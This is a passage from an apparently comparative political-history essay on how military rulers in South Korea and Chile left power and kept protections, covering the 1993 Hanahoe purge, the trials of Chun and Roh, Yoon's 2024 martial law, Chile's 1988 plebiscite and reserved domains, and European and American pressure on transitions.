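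The South Korean officers had also kept the means to intervene. In July 1987 the army chief of staff told foreign reporters that "something unhappy" would happen if Kim Dae-jung ran. Other senior officers assured the Americans that they would accept an opposition victory by a popular majority. The CIA thought a coup just before the vote was more likely than one after it, when officers would have had to overthrow an elected president shortly before the Olympics. Because Roh won, nobody found out whether the army would have accepted defeat.

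Bae argues in *External Threats and Democratization from Military Rule* that another reason is a lasting foreign threat, which assures officers that they will keep their influence after leaving office because any government will need a strong army. He compares South Korea with Burma, where the army crushed a mass uprising in 1988 and kept power. This would ease the commitment problem without any written promise, since North Korea's army would still be there after the election. But South Korean officers had also used the North Korean threat to justify the coups of 1961 and 1980, and in 1987 many feared that Kim Dae-jung would cut military spending anyway.

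Roh's victory protected the army better than it protected Chun. The ruling party lost its majority in the National Assembly in April 1988, and the opposition held televised hearings on Gwangju and on corruption. Chun apologised to the nation that November and withdrew to a Buddhist temple. The next month Roh replaced 20 ministers to distance his government from Chun's, but the opposition said this still wasn't the break he had promised, the Los Angeles Times reported in *S. Korea President Fires 20, Fails to Quiet Critics*. Roh ordered the security command to stop spying on civilians, but it kept at least 1,300 politicians, trade unionists, academics and others under surveillance.

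Roh needed a majority, and in 1990 Kim Young-sam merged his party with the ruling one. According to the Korea Times (2014), the merger shocked many of Kim's supporters. It also made him the ruling party's candidate in December 1992, and he won with 42% of the vote.

### Eleven days into the presidency

Kim Young-sam believed he would not be safe from a coup until he had broken the officers' political power. He already had a defence minister from outside Hanahoe. On 8 March 1993, eleven days after his inauguration, he dismissed the army chief of staff, Kim Jin-young, and the head of the security command, Seo Wan-soo. Kim Jin-young was one of the colonels who had turned against the capital garrison's commander in 1979. The Asia Business Daily's *Targeting Hanahoe Immediately After 1993 Presidential Inauguration* recounts that the president first asked his defence minister when he could replace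 them, and the minister told him he could do so whenever he chose to use his authority as commander. The president also downgraded the security command to a two-star post.

Removing those two men first made the rest easier, because the army's chief of staff and the head of the security command, which watched for disloyalty within the army, were together best placed to organise resistance. The president replaced the commanders of the special forces and the capital's garrison in early April. On 24 May he fired three more generals, including the chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, for breaking the chain of command in 1979. An air force general became chairman, the first from outside the army.

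The president then removed three generals, 47 colonels and more than a thousand other staff from the security command, closed its civilian surveillance bureau, and made its commander report to the defence ministry instead of directly to him.

Kuehn cites an estimate that the purge removed over a thousand officers by the end of the year. Hanahoe had only a few hundred members, so the figure must include non-members, and it may overlap with the cuts at the security command.

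### Why nobody resisted

Individual members protested and veterans' groups issued warnings, but no unit moved against the government. Kuehn attributes this to the officers' own interests. Competition for posts above colonel was fierce, and most officers had lost out to Hanahoe members for years. Removing those members opened up their posts, and because everyone knew who belonged to the group, other officers could believe the purge would not reach them.

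Kuehn also argues that the president hesitated until the spring of 1993, when an officer made a list of members public and this showed him how divided the army was. The dates don't fit this well, because he had dismissed the two most important commanders weeks earlier. However, a magazine had already published a list of names in the autumn of 1992. The spring list probably helped him widen the purge more than start it.

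He also made the purge less frightening for those who lost their jobs. In May 1993 his spokesman said no member of the military would face punishment, and he ruled out arresting Chun, Roh or anyone else over Gwangju, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Korea Generals Ousted Over '79 Coup* (1993).

Officers from outside Hanahoe took over the senior posts, but favouritism in promotions continued. Later presidents often preferred officers from their own home regions, and newspapers regularly reported on new cliques. These networks had far less power than Hanahoe, which had controlled intelligence, the capital's troops and the joint chiefs at the same time.

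### The trials of Chun and Roh

Victims of the 1979 coup filed complaints anyway. In October 1994 prosecutors concluded that the coup had been a mutiny but declined to charge anyone. In July 1995 they again declined to bring charges, this time over Gwangju, reasoning that courts could not judge a coup that had succeeded.

That October an opposition politician revealed that Roh had hidden a slush fund. Roh admitted to collecting about 500 billion won from businesses while he was president, and prosecutors arrested him in November. The opposition suspected that some of the money had paid for Kim Young-sam's 1992 campaign, so Kim had a strong reason to distance himself from Roh. Kim reversed his position and told his party to draft a special law on the events of 1979 and 1980. Prosecutors arrested Chun on 3 December, and the Assembly passed the law on 19 December.

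The 15-year time limit for prosecuting the 1979 coup had run out. The special law treated the limit as suspended while Chun and Roh were president, because no prosecutor could realistically have charged them then. In February 1996, five of the nine judges on the Constitutional Court found this at least partly unconstitutional, but striking down a law takes six votes, so the law stood.

In August 1996 a Seoul court sentenced Chun to death and Roh to 22 and a half years in prison for mutiny, treason and corruption. In December an appeals court reduced Chun's sentence to life and Roh's to 17 years, and the Supreme Court upheld the reduced sentences in April 1997. Prosecutors had also charged 14 other officers.

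Kim Dae-jung won the presidential election that December. Two days later, he and Kim Young-sam agreed to pardon both men, who went free on 22 December after about two years in custody. Kim Dae-jung, whom one of Chun's military courts had sentenced to death in 1980, said he wanted national reconciliation.

### Did the trials break a bargain?

No agreement in 1987 promised Chun and Roh immunity, and the opposition never offered it. The two men relied on winning elections, which worked until a president from their own party decided he would gain more by prosecuting them than by protecting them.

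Chun's supporters could reasonably complain that Kim Young-sam went back on the spokesman's public assurance of May 1993 within three years, with help from a law that reopened an expired case. But the assurance came five years after Chun had left office, so it could not have persuaded him to leave. Roh probably did expect better treatment, since he had helped Kim become the ruling party's candidate and then handed over power to him peacefully. The slush fund weakens his claim to it, because nobody had promised to overlook money that was still secret.

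The case is still a warning for rulers who are thinking of giving up power. Winning an election kept South Korea's officers safe for about five years, but they had no other protection once Hanahoe was purged. Argentina's officers had mutinied and won laws that protected them, but by 1995 the South Koreans who might have done the same no longer commanded any troops.

### Martial law on 3 December 2024

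Kuehn concluded in 2016 that civilian control in South Korea was robust, though he noted that the country had still not had a genuinely civilian defence minister. But in March 2017 the security command drew up a plan to impose martial law if the Constitutional Court refused to remove President Park Geun-hye and mass protests followed. The plan became public in 2018, and the government dissolved and replaced the command.

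Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol, a civilian and former prosecutor, declared martial law. He claimed that "anti-state forces" in the opposition, which controlled the Assembly, were paralysing the government. His defence minister and the head of military counterintelligence had both attended his high school. The troops he used came mainly from the special forces, the capital's garrison and counterintelligence, commands that Hanahoe had taken care to control.

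Lawmakers got past the soldiers and police surrounding the Assembly and voted to end martial law, which lasted about six hours. The soldiers did not fire on anyone. The former special forces commander, Kwak Jong-geun, attributes this to "the restraint and judgment of the soldiers on the ground" (Choi and Lee 2025, *Ex-Commander Kwak refutes Yoon's 'warning martial law' claim*). He had sent troops to the Assembly, so he has an interest in this account, but the Constitutional Court reached a similar view when it removed Yoon in April 2025. It said the Assembly could vote quickly because citizens resisted and the soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

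The purge of 1993 partly succeeded by this test. No faction of officers planned to take power for itself, and the army accepted the Assembly's vote and the president's removal. But the reform had concentrated on making the army obey the elected president and did much less to prepare commanders for an illegal order from him. Senior generals sent their troops when the president told them to, and the attempt failed partly because the soldiers who reached the Assembly were reluctant to use force.

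Courts have so far punished the attempt severely. Yoon received a life sentence on 19 February 2026 for leading an insurrection. He has appealed, prosecutors are seeking the death penalty, and the appeals court is due to rule on 26 January 2027, according to UA.News' *Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*. He is also appealing a 30-year sentence over drone flights to Pyongyang in October 2024. Another sentence, of seven years for bypassing cabinet members, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using his security service to resist arrest, became final in July 2026.

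In November 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the declaration was unconstitutional and illegal (A News, *South Korea's top court overturns ex-Premier Han's 15-year prison sentence*, 2026). The same ruling overturned the 15-year sentence of Yoon's prime minister, Han Duck-soo, and sent his case back to the appeals court. By nine votes to three, the judges found that prosecutors had not proved he called a cabinet meeting in order to help Yoon (KSL, *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*). They upheld findings about his actions after the declaration, including that he discussed how to cut off power and water to critical media.

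The defence ministry has also punished officers below the top commanders, dismissing a brigadier general and two colonels (The Korea Times, *3 Army officers dismissed from military service*). An officer who receives an order like Yoon's now has reason to expect that obeying it could end his career. But Chun's case suggests that the president who gives such an order may not serve his full sentence, since Chun went home 16 months after a court sentenced him to death.

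## Chile since 1980: a constitution written to protect the outgoing rulers

Chile's officers lost the vote meant to keep their leader in power, but by then they had spent a decade writing laws to bind whoever governed next. *Actors and Contexts* calls this a "democratically disloyal" transfer, in which the outgoing regime leaves its supporters in key posts and tightly constrains the elected government. South Korea's officers, by contrast, had no legal protection when they left office, although the new president was from their own side.

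### The timetable

Voters approved the constitution on 11 September 1980, by 67% to 30% according to the official count. Chile had no electoral register at the time, and the opposition could barely campaign. An early plan gave Augusto Pinochet 16 years as president without another vote. The final text gave him eight, starting in March 1981. Before that term ended, the heads of the army, navy, air force and Carabineros (the national police) would name one candidate for the next eight years, and voters would approve or reject that candidate.

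According to *1988 Chilean presidential referendum*, an elected Congress would take office on 11 March 1990 whatever the result. If Yes won, the candidate would govern alongside Congress. If No won, Pinochet would stay for one more year, and an elected president would take office on the same day as Congress.

Dictators rarely set a written date on which they might have to leave power. Barros argues in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* that Chile's regime could bind itself this way because a group held power. Pinochet dominated the army, but the junta consisted of the four service chiefs and could pass laws only unanimously, so he needed the other services' votes. After he forced out the air force commander, Gustavo Leigh, in 1978, the other chiefs had reason to want rules that he could not change alone.

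The rules soon produced a result Pinochet had not planned. In 1985 the Constitutional Tribunal, whose members the regime had chosen, ruled by four votes to three that an independent electoral court had to oversee the plebiscite. Laws on voter registration, parties and polling-station observers followed.

Pinochet held the plebiscite because his own constitution required it, and cancelling it would have destroyed his legal claim to govern. He also expected to win. The economy was growing fast, the government dominated television, and, according to EBSCO's *Chilean Voters End Pinochet's Military Rule*, he had little reason to think Chileans would dare to vote against him. Several of the other commanders would have preferred a civilian candidate, but they nominated him in August 1988.

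### The night of 5 October 1988

The No won by 54.7% to 43%, or about 56 to 44 excluding blank and spoiled ballots. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that on the night of the vote, the government published an early count, based on 3% of the returns, that put Pinochet slightly ahead, and then almost stopped releasing results.

The opposition ran its own count, adding up by computer the reports of volunteers at polling stations all over the country. According to the US Defense Intelligence Agency report *Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite*, the government cut the other commanders off from the official results early in the evening, so they had to follow the opposition's count.

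They met Pinochet at the presidential palace at about one in the morning. On the way in, General Fernando Matthei of the air force told reporters that the No appeared to have won, to limit Pinochet's options. Pinochet had prepared a document for them to sign that would give him extraordinary powers, and he talked of using the armed forces to seize the capital. Matthei refused twice and told Pinochet he had had his chance as the official candidate and lost. Rodolfo Stange, the head of the Carabineros, also refused, as did Humberto Gordon, who represented the army itself.

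This account comes from an informant, and the agency marked it as not fully evaluated, but Matthei later told much the same story. Other evidence supports the claim that Pinochet meant to stay in power. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes declassified American documents, found several reports, written before the vote, of plans to stage violence and then annul the result. On the day of the vote, according to a CIA informant, the Carabineros refused an order to lift the cordon that kept demonstrators off the capital's streets. American officials had warned the regime against cancelling the vote.

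The commanders' refusal stopped Pinochet that night, and the parallel count and the constitution help to explain why they refused. Once the opposition and the foreign press had the real figures, the junta could not claim a narrow Yes and would have had to overturn a known result by force. Its members stood to gain little from that, because under the constitution they would govern for another 17 months after a No, and their services would keep most of their autonomy afterwards. Pinochet could command the army until 1998.

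### The bargain of 1989

The opposition had won the plebiscite under a constitution it regarded as illegitimate. Patricio Aylwin, the Christian Democrat who led the No alliance and expected to become president, chose to negotiate changes before the opposition took office. According to Country Studies' *The Constitutional Reforms of 1989*, he feared that government hardliners could obstruct the transition if the talks failed, and he did not want to spend his term fighting for reforms he could not pass.

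Voters approved the resulting package of 54 amendments in July 1989. It lifted a ban on parties with Marxist programmes, raised the number of elected senators from 26 to 38, and added a civilian to the National Security Council so that the commanders no longer outnumbered civilians. It also removed a rule requiring some amendments to pass two successive Congresses.

In return, the military gained protection for its internal affairs. The law on the armed forces became an "organic constitutional law", which Congress could change only with the votes of four-sevenths of all deputies and senators. The junta wrote that law shortly before the handover. *You Win Some, You Lose Some* (2018) describes a trade in which the military gave up provisions for supervising democracy and won more autonomy. According to the paper, the opposition could accept or reject the government's proposals but not modify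 them. Uggla (2018), in *"For a Few Senators More"?*, similarly finds that the reform removed the most blatantly authoritarian clauses but kept the institutions that later constrained the elected governments.

### What protected the officers

| Protection | How it worked | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesty of 1978 | Barred punishment for crimes committed between 11 September 1973 and 10 March 1978, except the murder of the exile Orlando Letelier in Washington | Courts narrowed it from 1998; Congress has not repealed it |
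| Appointed senators | Nine of 47 seats. The Security Council filled four with former commanders, the Supreme Court filled three and the president two | Abolished in 2005; the last ones left in 2006 |
| Two-seat electoral system | Every district elected two members, and a list won both seats only with more than twice the votes of the next list | Replaced in 2015 |
| Commanders' tenure | The president could not dismiss a service chief during his four-year term without the Security Council's consent | 2005 |
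| National Security Council | Commanders held half the votes, and any two members could call a meeting | Purely advisory since 2005, and only the president can convene it |
| Copper law | Gave the armed forces 10% of the state copper company's export sales to buy weapons, outside the normal budget | Repealed in 2019 |
| Pinochet's posts | Army commander until March 1998, then senator for life | He resigned from the Senate in 2002 |

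The appointed senators blocked more than anything else on the list. Aylwin won the presidency in December 1989, and his centre-left coalition took 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats, against 16 for the right. Abolishing the appointed seats required three-fifths of the Senate. If only elected senators had voted, that would have meant 23 votes, and the coalition would have needed one conservative. The nine appointed senators raised the membership to 47 and the threshold to 29, so the coalition needed seven more votes, all from conservatives or from the people whose seats it wanted to abolish. Changing the rules on the commanders took two-thirds, or 32 votes. The coalition could lose even on an ordinary law, because 22 is less than half of 47. Aylwin's successor, Eduardo Frei, tried to abolish the appointed seats and lost in the Senate in 1996.

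The two-seat system also helped the outgoing rulers' allies. In western Santiago in 1989, the coalition's two candidates won about 31% each. Jaime Guzmán, the lawyer who had done most to shape the constitution, came third with 17% but took the second seat, because the coalition needed double the right's combined 32.5% to win both seats and got 62%. Nationally, though, the coalition won 58% of the elected seats with about 55% of the vote. The system mainly hurt small parties such as the Communists, who had no seats in Congress until 2010.

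### Soldiers in the street, 1990 and 1993

Pinochet twice used the army to show Aylwin's government the limits of its power. In December 1990, while a congressional committee was investigating payments of about $3 million from the army to his son, he ordered troops across the country to their barracks on alert. The army called it a readiness exercise. On 28 May 1993, when Aylwin was abroad and the case was about to reopen, paratroopers in combat gear surrounded the army's headquarters, opposite the presidential palace, while the generals met inside.

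Both episodes got results, though neither was an attempt to take power. After the second, Aylwin proposed a law that would have let officers testify in secret about the disappeared, but it failed in Congress. In 1995 Frei had the case against Pinochet's son closed, citing reasons of state.

Frei met the same resistance when he tried to remove a commander. In 1994 a judge accused Stange of obstructing the investigation of three murders that police committed in 1985. Frei asked him to resign. Stange refused, and the president could not dismiss him. Stange stayed in his post for more than a year and later won a seat in the Senate.

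### London and the courts

Pinochet gave up command of the army on 10 March 1998 and became a senator for life the next day. On 16 October, British police arrested him in London, where he was recovering from back surgery, on a warrant from the Spanish judge Baltasar Garzón. Britain's highest court ruled in March 1999 that a former head of state had no immunity for torture, although it limited the case to acts after December 1988. The home secretary released Pinochet on health grounds in March 2000, 503 days after his arrest.

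Chile's constitution could not protect Pinochet from a foreign court. His government had planned for hostile politicians at home but had not considered that he might be arrested at a clinic in London. The arrest also affected events in Chile, because Frei's government had asked for his return on the ground that Chilean courts could try him. In August 2000 the Supreme Court voted 14 to six to remove his immunity as a senator. It closed the case in 2002 because he had dementia, and he gave up his seat. Judges later resumed proceedings against him over other killings and secret bank accounts, but he died in December 2006 without being convicted.

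The courts had begun to change before Pinochet's arrest. The Supreme Court upheld the amnesty in 1990, when many of its judges were his appointees. By 1998 a reform had enlarged the court and retired older judges. That September, a month before the arrest, the court reopened a disappearance case because the Geneva Conventions might apply. In July 1999 it accepted that disappearances were continuing kidnappings and so fell outside the amnesty. Brazilian prosecutors now make a similar argument about hidden bodies.

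In 2006 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Chile could not apply the amnesty to crimes against humanity. Chile's Supreme Court, which had already refused to apply it to disappearances, then refused to apply it to killings where the body had been found. The amnesty is still law, but it no longer protects officers from prosecution.

### How the guarantees lapsed

The right agreed to abolish the appointed Senate seats once they no longer helped it. Frei had filled some of them with his own choices, and he became a senator for life in 2000 because the constitution gave a seat to any president who had served six continuous years. His successor, Ricardo Lagos, was due to join him in 2006. Congress passed the reform almost unanimously in August 2005. By then the army's commander, Juan Emilio Cheyre, had publicly accepted that the army bore responsibility for past abuses, and no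 unit objected.

The copper law outlasted the other reserved domains. It dated from 1958, but the military government had changed the payment to a share of the state copper company's sales, so the armed forces received money even when the company made a loss. When copper prices were high, they received more than $1 billion a year. Congress could not easily check how officers spent the money, and from 2015 investigators uncovered large frauds. The 2019 repeal moved military purchases into a fund under ordinary political control and required the company to keep paying for some years, but to the Treasury.

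The guarantees therefore expired over about 30 years, and most of them were strongest in the first eight, when Pinochet still commanded the army. This supports the argument in *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar* (Fearon and Francois 2026) that outgoing rulers can accept terms they know will lapse, provided the terms lapse gradually and far enough in the future. Pinochet was 74 when he left the presidency, so a guarantee that lasted ten years covered most of the risk he still faced.

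Fearon and Francois also argue that a written veto does not protect anyone by itself, because a new government can declare the document illegitimate. They say the old rulers need direct control of money or other assets that the government cannot take by changing a law. Chile only partly fits this argument. The copper income helped the army, but Congress could end it by law and eventually did. The written vetoes lasted 15 years, probably because Pinochet still commanded the army for half that time and because conservative parties, with more than a third of the vote, had their own reasons to defend the vetoes.

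The officers who wrote the guarantees chose terms that suited men of their own age and protected younger men much less. No member of the junta ever served a prison sentence. Miguel Krassnoff, a junior officer in Pinochet's secret police, the DINA, was in his early forties when the regime ended and is now serving sentences that add up to more than 1,000 years.

### What the guarantees cost

The regime left more than 3,200 people dead or disappeared, according to Caracol Radio's *Justicia chilena rebaja penas a presos por abusos sexuales y crímenes* (2026). Most of their families waited more than 20 years for a trial, and many parents died before one took place. Chile's prison service counted 738 convicted prisoners over 70 at the end of 2025, 365 of them serving sentences for crimes against humanity. Their ages partly reflect the delay, since a man who is 78 today was in his twenties at the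 time of the coup.

Elected governments could pass only what conservatives would accept. Guzmán had wanted this, and wrote in 1979 that the rules should leave opponents who came to power little choice but to govern much as his own side would. Elected governments kept the regime's private pension funds and much of its health and education systems for decades, though it is hard to know how much they would have changed without that constraint.

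The concessions to the outgoing rulers were arguably worth making. Chile had no mutiny like Argentina's, poverty fell sharply in the 1990s, and power passed peacefully between left and right. The political scientist Patricio Navia counts 43 constitutional reforms after the return of democracy and argues that Chileans should be proud of building a full democracy inside a constitution designed to prevent one. The weakness in this defence is that the people who suffered from the concessions had not agreed to them. Prisoners' widows, for example, had no say in either the amnesty or the bargain of 1989.

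Many Chileans also still resented the constitution after its worst clauses were gone. In October 2019 a rise in metro fares set off months of mass protests, and the parties offered a new constitution to calm them. In 2020, 78% of voters supported writing one.

### Two drafts, two rejections

An elected convention with a left-wing majority wrote the first draft, and 62% of voters rejected it on 4 September 2022. Alemán and Navia (2023), in *Chile’s Failed Constitution*, attribute the defeat to a text far more radical than most Chileans wanted and to mistakes by inexperienced members. The hard-right Republican Party dominated the body that wrote the second draft. WUSF (2023) reported before the vote that many Chileans thought this draft was worse than the existing constitution. About 56% of voters rejected it on 17 December 2023.

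Chile still has the constitution of 1980, heavily amended, and voters have twice rejected a replacement. In 2022 Congress lowered the threshold for amending it to four-sevenths. The appointed senators are also gone, so the text that once constrained elected governments is now easier to change than it has ever been under democracy.

### Should the convicted officers go home?

Many of the convicted officers are in Punta Peuco, a prison north of Santiago that Frei's government opened in 1995 for men convicted of the dictatorship's crimes. On 4 March 2026 the Senate gave initial approval, by 23 votes to 22, to a bill that would let seriously ill or elderly prisoners serve their sentences at home. Both sides expected the bill to help the officers, and the prison figures in El País' *Chile discute una ley que posibilita que los violadores de derechos humanos* (2026) show why.

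Supporters presented the bill as a humanitarian measure for all prisoners. Carlos Gajardo, a former prosecutor, replied that terminally ill prisoners can already move to house arrest, and accused the right of passing a disguised amnesty (Infobae's *Polémica en Chile por ley que busca suspender o conmutar penas*, 2026). Amnesty International's Chilean director objected that the bill does not require prisoners to cooperate with the courts or acknowledge the harm they did (El Ciudadano's *Amnesty International Raises Alarm Over Prison Release Law*). Cooperation matters because some of these men may know where victims' bodies are.

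A week later José Antonio Kast, the Republican leader and a defender of Pinochet's government, became president. He did not immediately free anyone, and the subject divided his coalition. In June a senator from the National Libertarian Party introduced an amnesty for former soldiers and police, covering both the dictatorship and the protests of 2019. The government stayed out of the debate, and the opposition senators who chaired the relevant committees refused to schedule the bill (La Tercera's *Ofensiva de libertarios se pone cuesta arriba*). Opposition deputies instead wanted an amendment barring presidential pardons for crimes against humanity, which would need the votes of four-sevenths of the lower house (La Tercera's *Indultos presidenciales* (2026)).

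In October journalists revealed that the justice ministry had shortened the sentences of 56 people convicted of sexual offences against minors. The minister, Fernando Rabat, once Pinochet's defence lawyer, then confirmed that he had also shortened the sentences of two Punta Peuco inmates convicted of kidnapping and torture. He said that every government in the past 20 years except the previous one, led by the left-wing Gabriel Boric, had granted such reductions to soldiers, and that the Supreme Court had overturned at least four of Boric's refusals (El Mostrador, *Es cierto*, 2026). Three people convicted of the dictatorship's crimes went free after reductions, according to El Clarín de Chile's *Caso Rabat* (2026).

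Deputies tried to impeach Rabat, partly over these cases. On 30 November, 75 voted in favour, 69 voted against and nine abstained, so the case did not go to the Senate (El Mostrador, *Triunfo pírrico*, 2026). The government meanwhile backed a bill to repeal the law that allows sentence reductions for good conduct (T13, *Los detalles del polémico proyecto de rebaja de penas*, 2026). On 2 December Kast was still complaining that a Senate committee had delayed the bill.

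Repeal might not affect the officers already in Punta Peuco. In 2022, Congress excluded people convicted of sexual offences against minors from these reductions. Rabat argues, according to La República's *El Gobierno de Kast justifica la decisión de rebajar la condena* (2026), that the exclusion cannot apply to anyone sentenced before it took effect. If the courts accept that argument, officers sentenced before the repeal could make it too.

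## Outside pressure: European Community membership and the United States

Pinochet's arrest in London came after he had left government. More often, foreign governments tried to influence armies that were still deciding whether to give up power or had just done so. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, could offer membership. The United States could use alliances, loans and money, and it had spent years supporting some of the regimes it later pressed to hold elections.

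### Who could join the Community

The 1957 Treaty of Rome allowed any European state to apply to join the Community, and its article on membership did not mention democracy. *Report by Willi Birkelbach on the political and institutional aspects of accession* (Birkelbach, 1962), written by a German Social Democrat, set out geographic, economic and political conditions for joining. The political condition required members to guarantee democratic practices and basic freedoms. The Community's parliamentary assembly had adopted the report unanimously in December 1961.

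Two months later, Franco's Spain asked for an association agreement, a looser tie that could lead to membership. *Tagungen* (1962), a German account of the assembly's March session, reports Birkelbach's argument that the treaty ruled out even cooperation with dictatorships. The Commission, the Community's executive, replied in effect that it had no time for the arguments now and would weigh them later. In May, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly recommended exploring an economic deal in *Possibility of some form of economic agreement between Spain and the EEC* (1962), but noted that Spain would have to change its constitution before any political association.

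Spain eventually signed a preferential trade agreement in 1970 without changing its constitution, so Franco got much of the commercial benefit of Europe while remaining a dictator. He did lose at least one supporter over the earlier rebuff. *The role of Ambassador José María de Areilza in the negotiations* reports that Areilza resigned in 1964 because the talks were slow and the regime's refusal to change made full integration impossible. He became foreign minister in the first government after Franco's death and toured European capitals promising reform.

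Greece had an association agreement with the European Community when the colonels took power in 1967. The Community froze the parts it had not yet carried out, including further loans and talks on farm policy, but kept cutting tariffs on schedule. The colonels stayed in power for seven years and fell because of the Cyprus crisis, so the freeze probably did little to remove them. The freeze mattered more afterwards, because Karamanlis could offer Greeks a benefit the colonels had been unable to get.

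Greece applied for membership in June 1975, Portugal in March 1977 and Spain in July 1977, six weeks after its first free election. The Commission wanted Greece to wait because its economy was weak, but the member governments overruled it, partly to support the new democracy. Greece joined in 1981. Spain and Portugal had to wait until 1986, largely because France feared competition from Spanish farmers.

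### Who wanted to join

Spanish officers had little to gain from Community membership. Exporters wanted it because the Community bought nearly half of what Spain sold abroad, and all the main parties, including the Communists, supported the application. The prospect of membership therefore influenced the army only indirectly, through people whose support a military government would have needed.

Spain was negotiating entry to the European Community when Tejero stormed parliament in February 1981, so the prospect of membership did not deter the plotters. It may have left them more isolated, since a successful coup would have ended the talks and turned businessmen against the new government. Nobody can test this properly, because the coup failed for other reasons within a day.

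Turkey also had an association agreement, but its generals seized power in September 1980. The Community withheld an aid package. The generals called an election in 1983, but they held it under a constitution they had written and vetoed many of the candidates.

### What NATO offered officers

NATO could offer officers things they wanted, such as modern equipment, training with richer armies and a job other than policing their own country. But it didn't require its members to be democracies. Portugal was a founding member under Salazar, Greece stayed in throughout the colonels' rule, and Turkey was a member when its army carried out the coups of 1960 and 1980.

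NATO was more useful once an army was already leaving politics. Portugal's army had lost its main job when the colonial wars ended, and after the moderates won in November 1975 it formed a brigade for NATO, which its allies helped equip. This gave officers a professional reason to want the chain of command restored, as Eanes did.

Spain joined NATO in May 1982, but officers still planned a coup for that October. In a referendum in March 1986, about 53% of voters chose to stay in, on terms that kept Spain out of the integrated military command. By then parliament had passed most of Serra's main reforms. NATO membership probably made those reforms easier for officers to accept, but it cannot explain why the government could impose them.

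### Money for Portuguese parties

Foreigners had more direct influence over Portugal's parties, most of which had a year to build an organisation before the election of April 1975. Soares and other exiles had founded the Socialist Party in West Germany in 1973, with help from the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which is close to the German Social Democrats. After the coup, the foundation and several European socialist parties sent money and organisers. Foundations linked to other West German parties helped the PPD and the CDS, and the Soviet Union funded the Communists.

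The American government was divided over Portugal. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, thought the country might be lost to the Communists and considered isolating it as a warning to others. Frank Carlucci, his ambassador in Lisbon, argued for backing the moderates, and his view eventually prevailed. In September 1975, American newspapers reported that the CIA was sending the Socialists money through Western European parties.

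The Community's leaders announced in July 1975 that they could support only a pluralist democracy, and they approved emergency loans in October, after Gonçalves had lost his post.

Foreign money alone cannot explain the election result. The Communists had Soviet funding and the best organisation in the country, but they won 12%. The money probably mattered most in the summer of 1975, when the Socialists and the PPD had to keep their organisations going outside the government. Even then, troops decided the outcome on 25 November.

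### Reagan's letter to Chun

The United States dealt with Chun Doo-hwan as South Korea's ruler before he formally became president. Shorrock (2020), in *Box 2, File 7 (1979-1980)*, lists cables from July and August 1980 instructing the American ambassador on what to tell Chun, including two about the fact that he was about to become president. Reagan received Chun at the White House in February 1981, shortly after Chun commuted Kim Dae-jung's death sentence. According to The Asan Forum's *The Case of South Korea*, many Korean progressives still believe that American support for Chun and his predecessors came at the expense of democracy.

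In April 1985 Reagan again praised Chun, this time for relaxing political restrictions and planning to hand over power in 1988, while American officials played down the remaining abuses (Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Accents the Positive, Praises S. Korea for Political Relaxation*). The praise helped in one way, by putting Chun's promise to leave on record with his most important ally, and two years later Reagan asked him to keep it.

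White House staff were discussing a letter to Chun by 3 June 1987, a week before the mass protests began, according to a list of withheld documents in the Reagan Library's *Korea* file for early June. Chun had written to Reagan in April, so the staff may at first have been discussing an ordinary reply.

The final text of the letter reached Seoul on the night of 17 June. Thomas Dunlop, the embassy's political counsellor, recalls in ADST's *Avoiding Martial Law in South Korea, 1987* (2013) that he asked the foreign ministry the next morning for an appointment. He was told that Chun would not see the ambassador, James Lilley, and that the embassy could post the letter or slip it under the door. Dunlop shouted down the phone until officials took the request more seriously, and the foreign minister offered an appointment for the following afternoon. By then Chun had decided on martial law. At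 about noon on 19 June, the radio announced that the prime minister would address the nation at midnight.

Lilley met Chun alone that afternoon. In his letter, Reagan warned that the alliance would come under severe strain if Chun called off the presidential election, and Lilley added that martial law would be a disaster for South Korea. Within two hours of Lilley's return to the embassy, the radio announced that the prime minister's speech had been cancelled.

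Dunlop later learned that some of Chun's top commanders had given Chun the same advice as the letter, and he thought the combined pressure was more than Chun could withstand. Chun still hadn't ruled out force, as he made clear when he met Kim Young-sam five days later. American officials also pressed the opposition. Lilley reportedly asked Kim to take a compromising attitude into that meeting (Los Angeles Times, 1987).

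Washington avoided taking credit in public. On the day Lilley delivered the letter, Reagan refused to say whether he had written one (Los Angeles Times' *‘Concerned’ U.S. Urges Seoul to Meet Protests With Restraint, Talks* (1987)). After Roh accepted the opposition's demands, the White House denied having stage-managed the compromise (Los Angeles Times' *White House Denies Role in S. Korea Compromise*). This discretion probably made it easier for Chun and Roh to concede without appearing to take orders.

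The United States had about 40,000 military personnel in South Korea in 1987, but it also had troops there in 1980, when Chun still took power. By 1987 the protests were much larger, and Seoul was due to host the Olympics the following year. In his speech accepting the ruling party's nomination, Roh said the Games were transforming the image of a country once synonymous with war and poverty. Chun had used the Games as a reason to postpone constitutional reform, but they also made it riskier for him to use the army, as many of his officers recognised.

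### Loans and voter registration in Chile

The United States worked against Chile's elected government before the 1973 coup and supported Pinochet afterwards. Congress stopped arms sales in 1976 over human rights abuses. Reagan's administration at first tried to repair relations but changed course in his second term, partly because it feared that Pinochet's refusal to leave would strengthen the Communists.

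Chile was deep in debt and needed loans from international development banks, where the United States had a large share of the votes. In 1985 American officials withheld support for several loans while Chile was under a state of siege, and Pinochet lifted it that June. In November 1986 the United States abstained on a World Bank loan of $250 million, which passed anyway. The abstention did Pinochet little direct harm, but it was a warning to him and his creditors that the next loan might be harder to get.

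American money for Chile's plebiscite is easier to connect to a result. In December 1987 Congress set aside $1 million for Chile through the National Endowment for Democracy, a body it funds to support parties and civic groups abroad. The U.S. aid agency gave Chilean civic groups another $1.2 million for a voter-registration campaign. About 7.4 million people registered, roughly nine in ten of those eligible. American funds also helped pay for the opposition's parallel vote count. The two grants came to about 30 cents per registered voter, and Chilean volunteers did almost all the work.

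### How much did outsiders matter?

In 1986 Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter concluded that domestic factors matter more than outside ones in transitions from authoritarian rule. They argued that every transition begins, directly or indirectly, with important divisions inside the regime.

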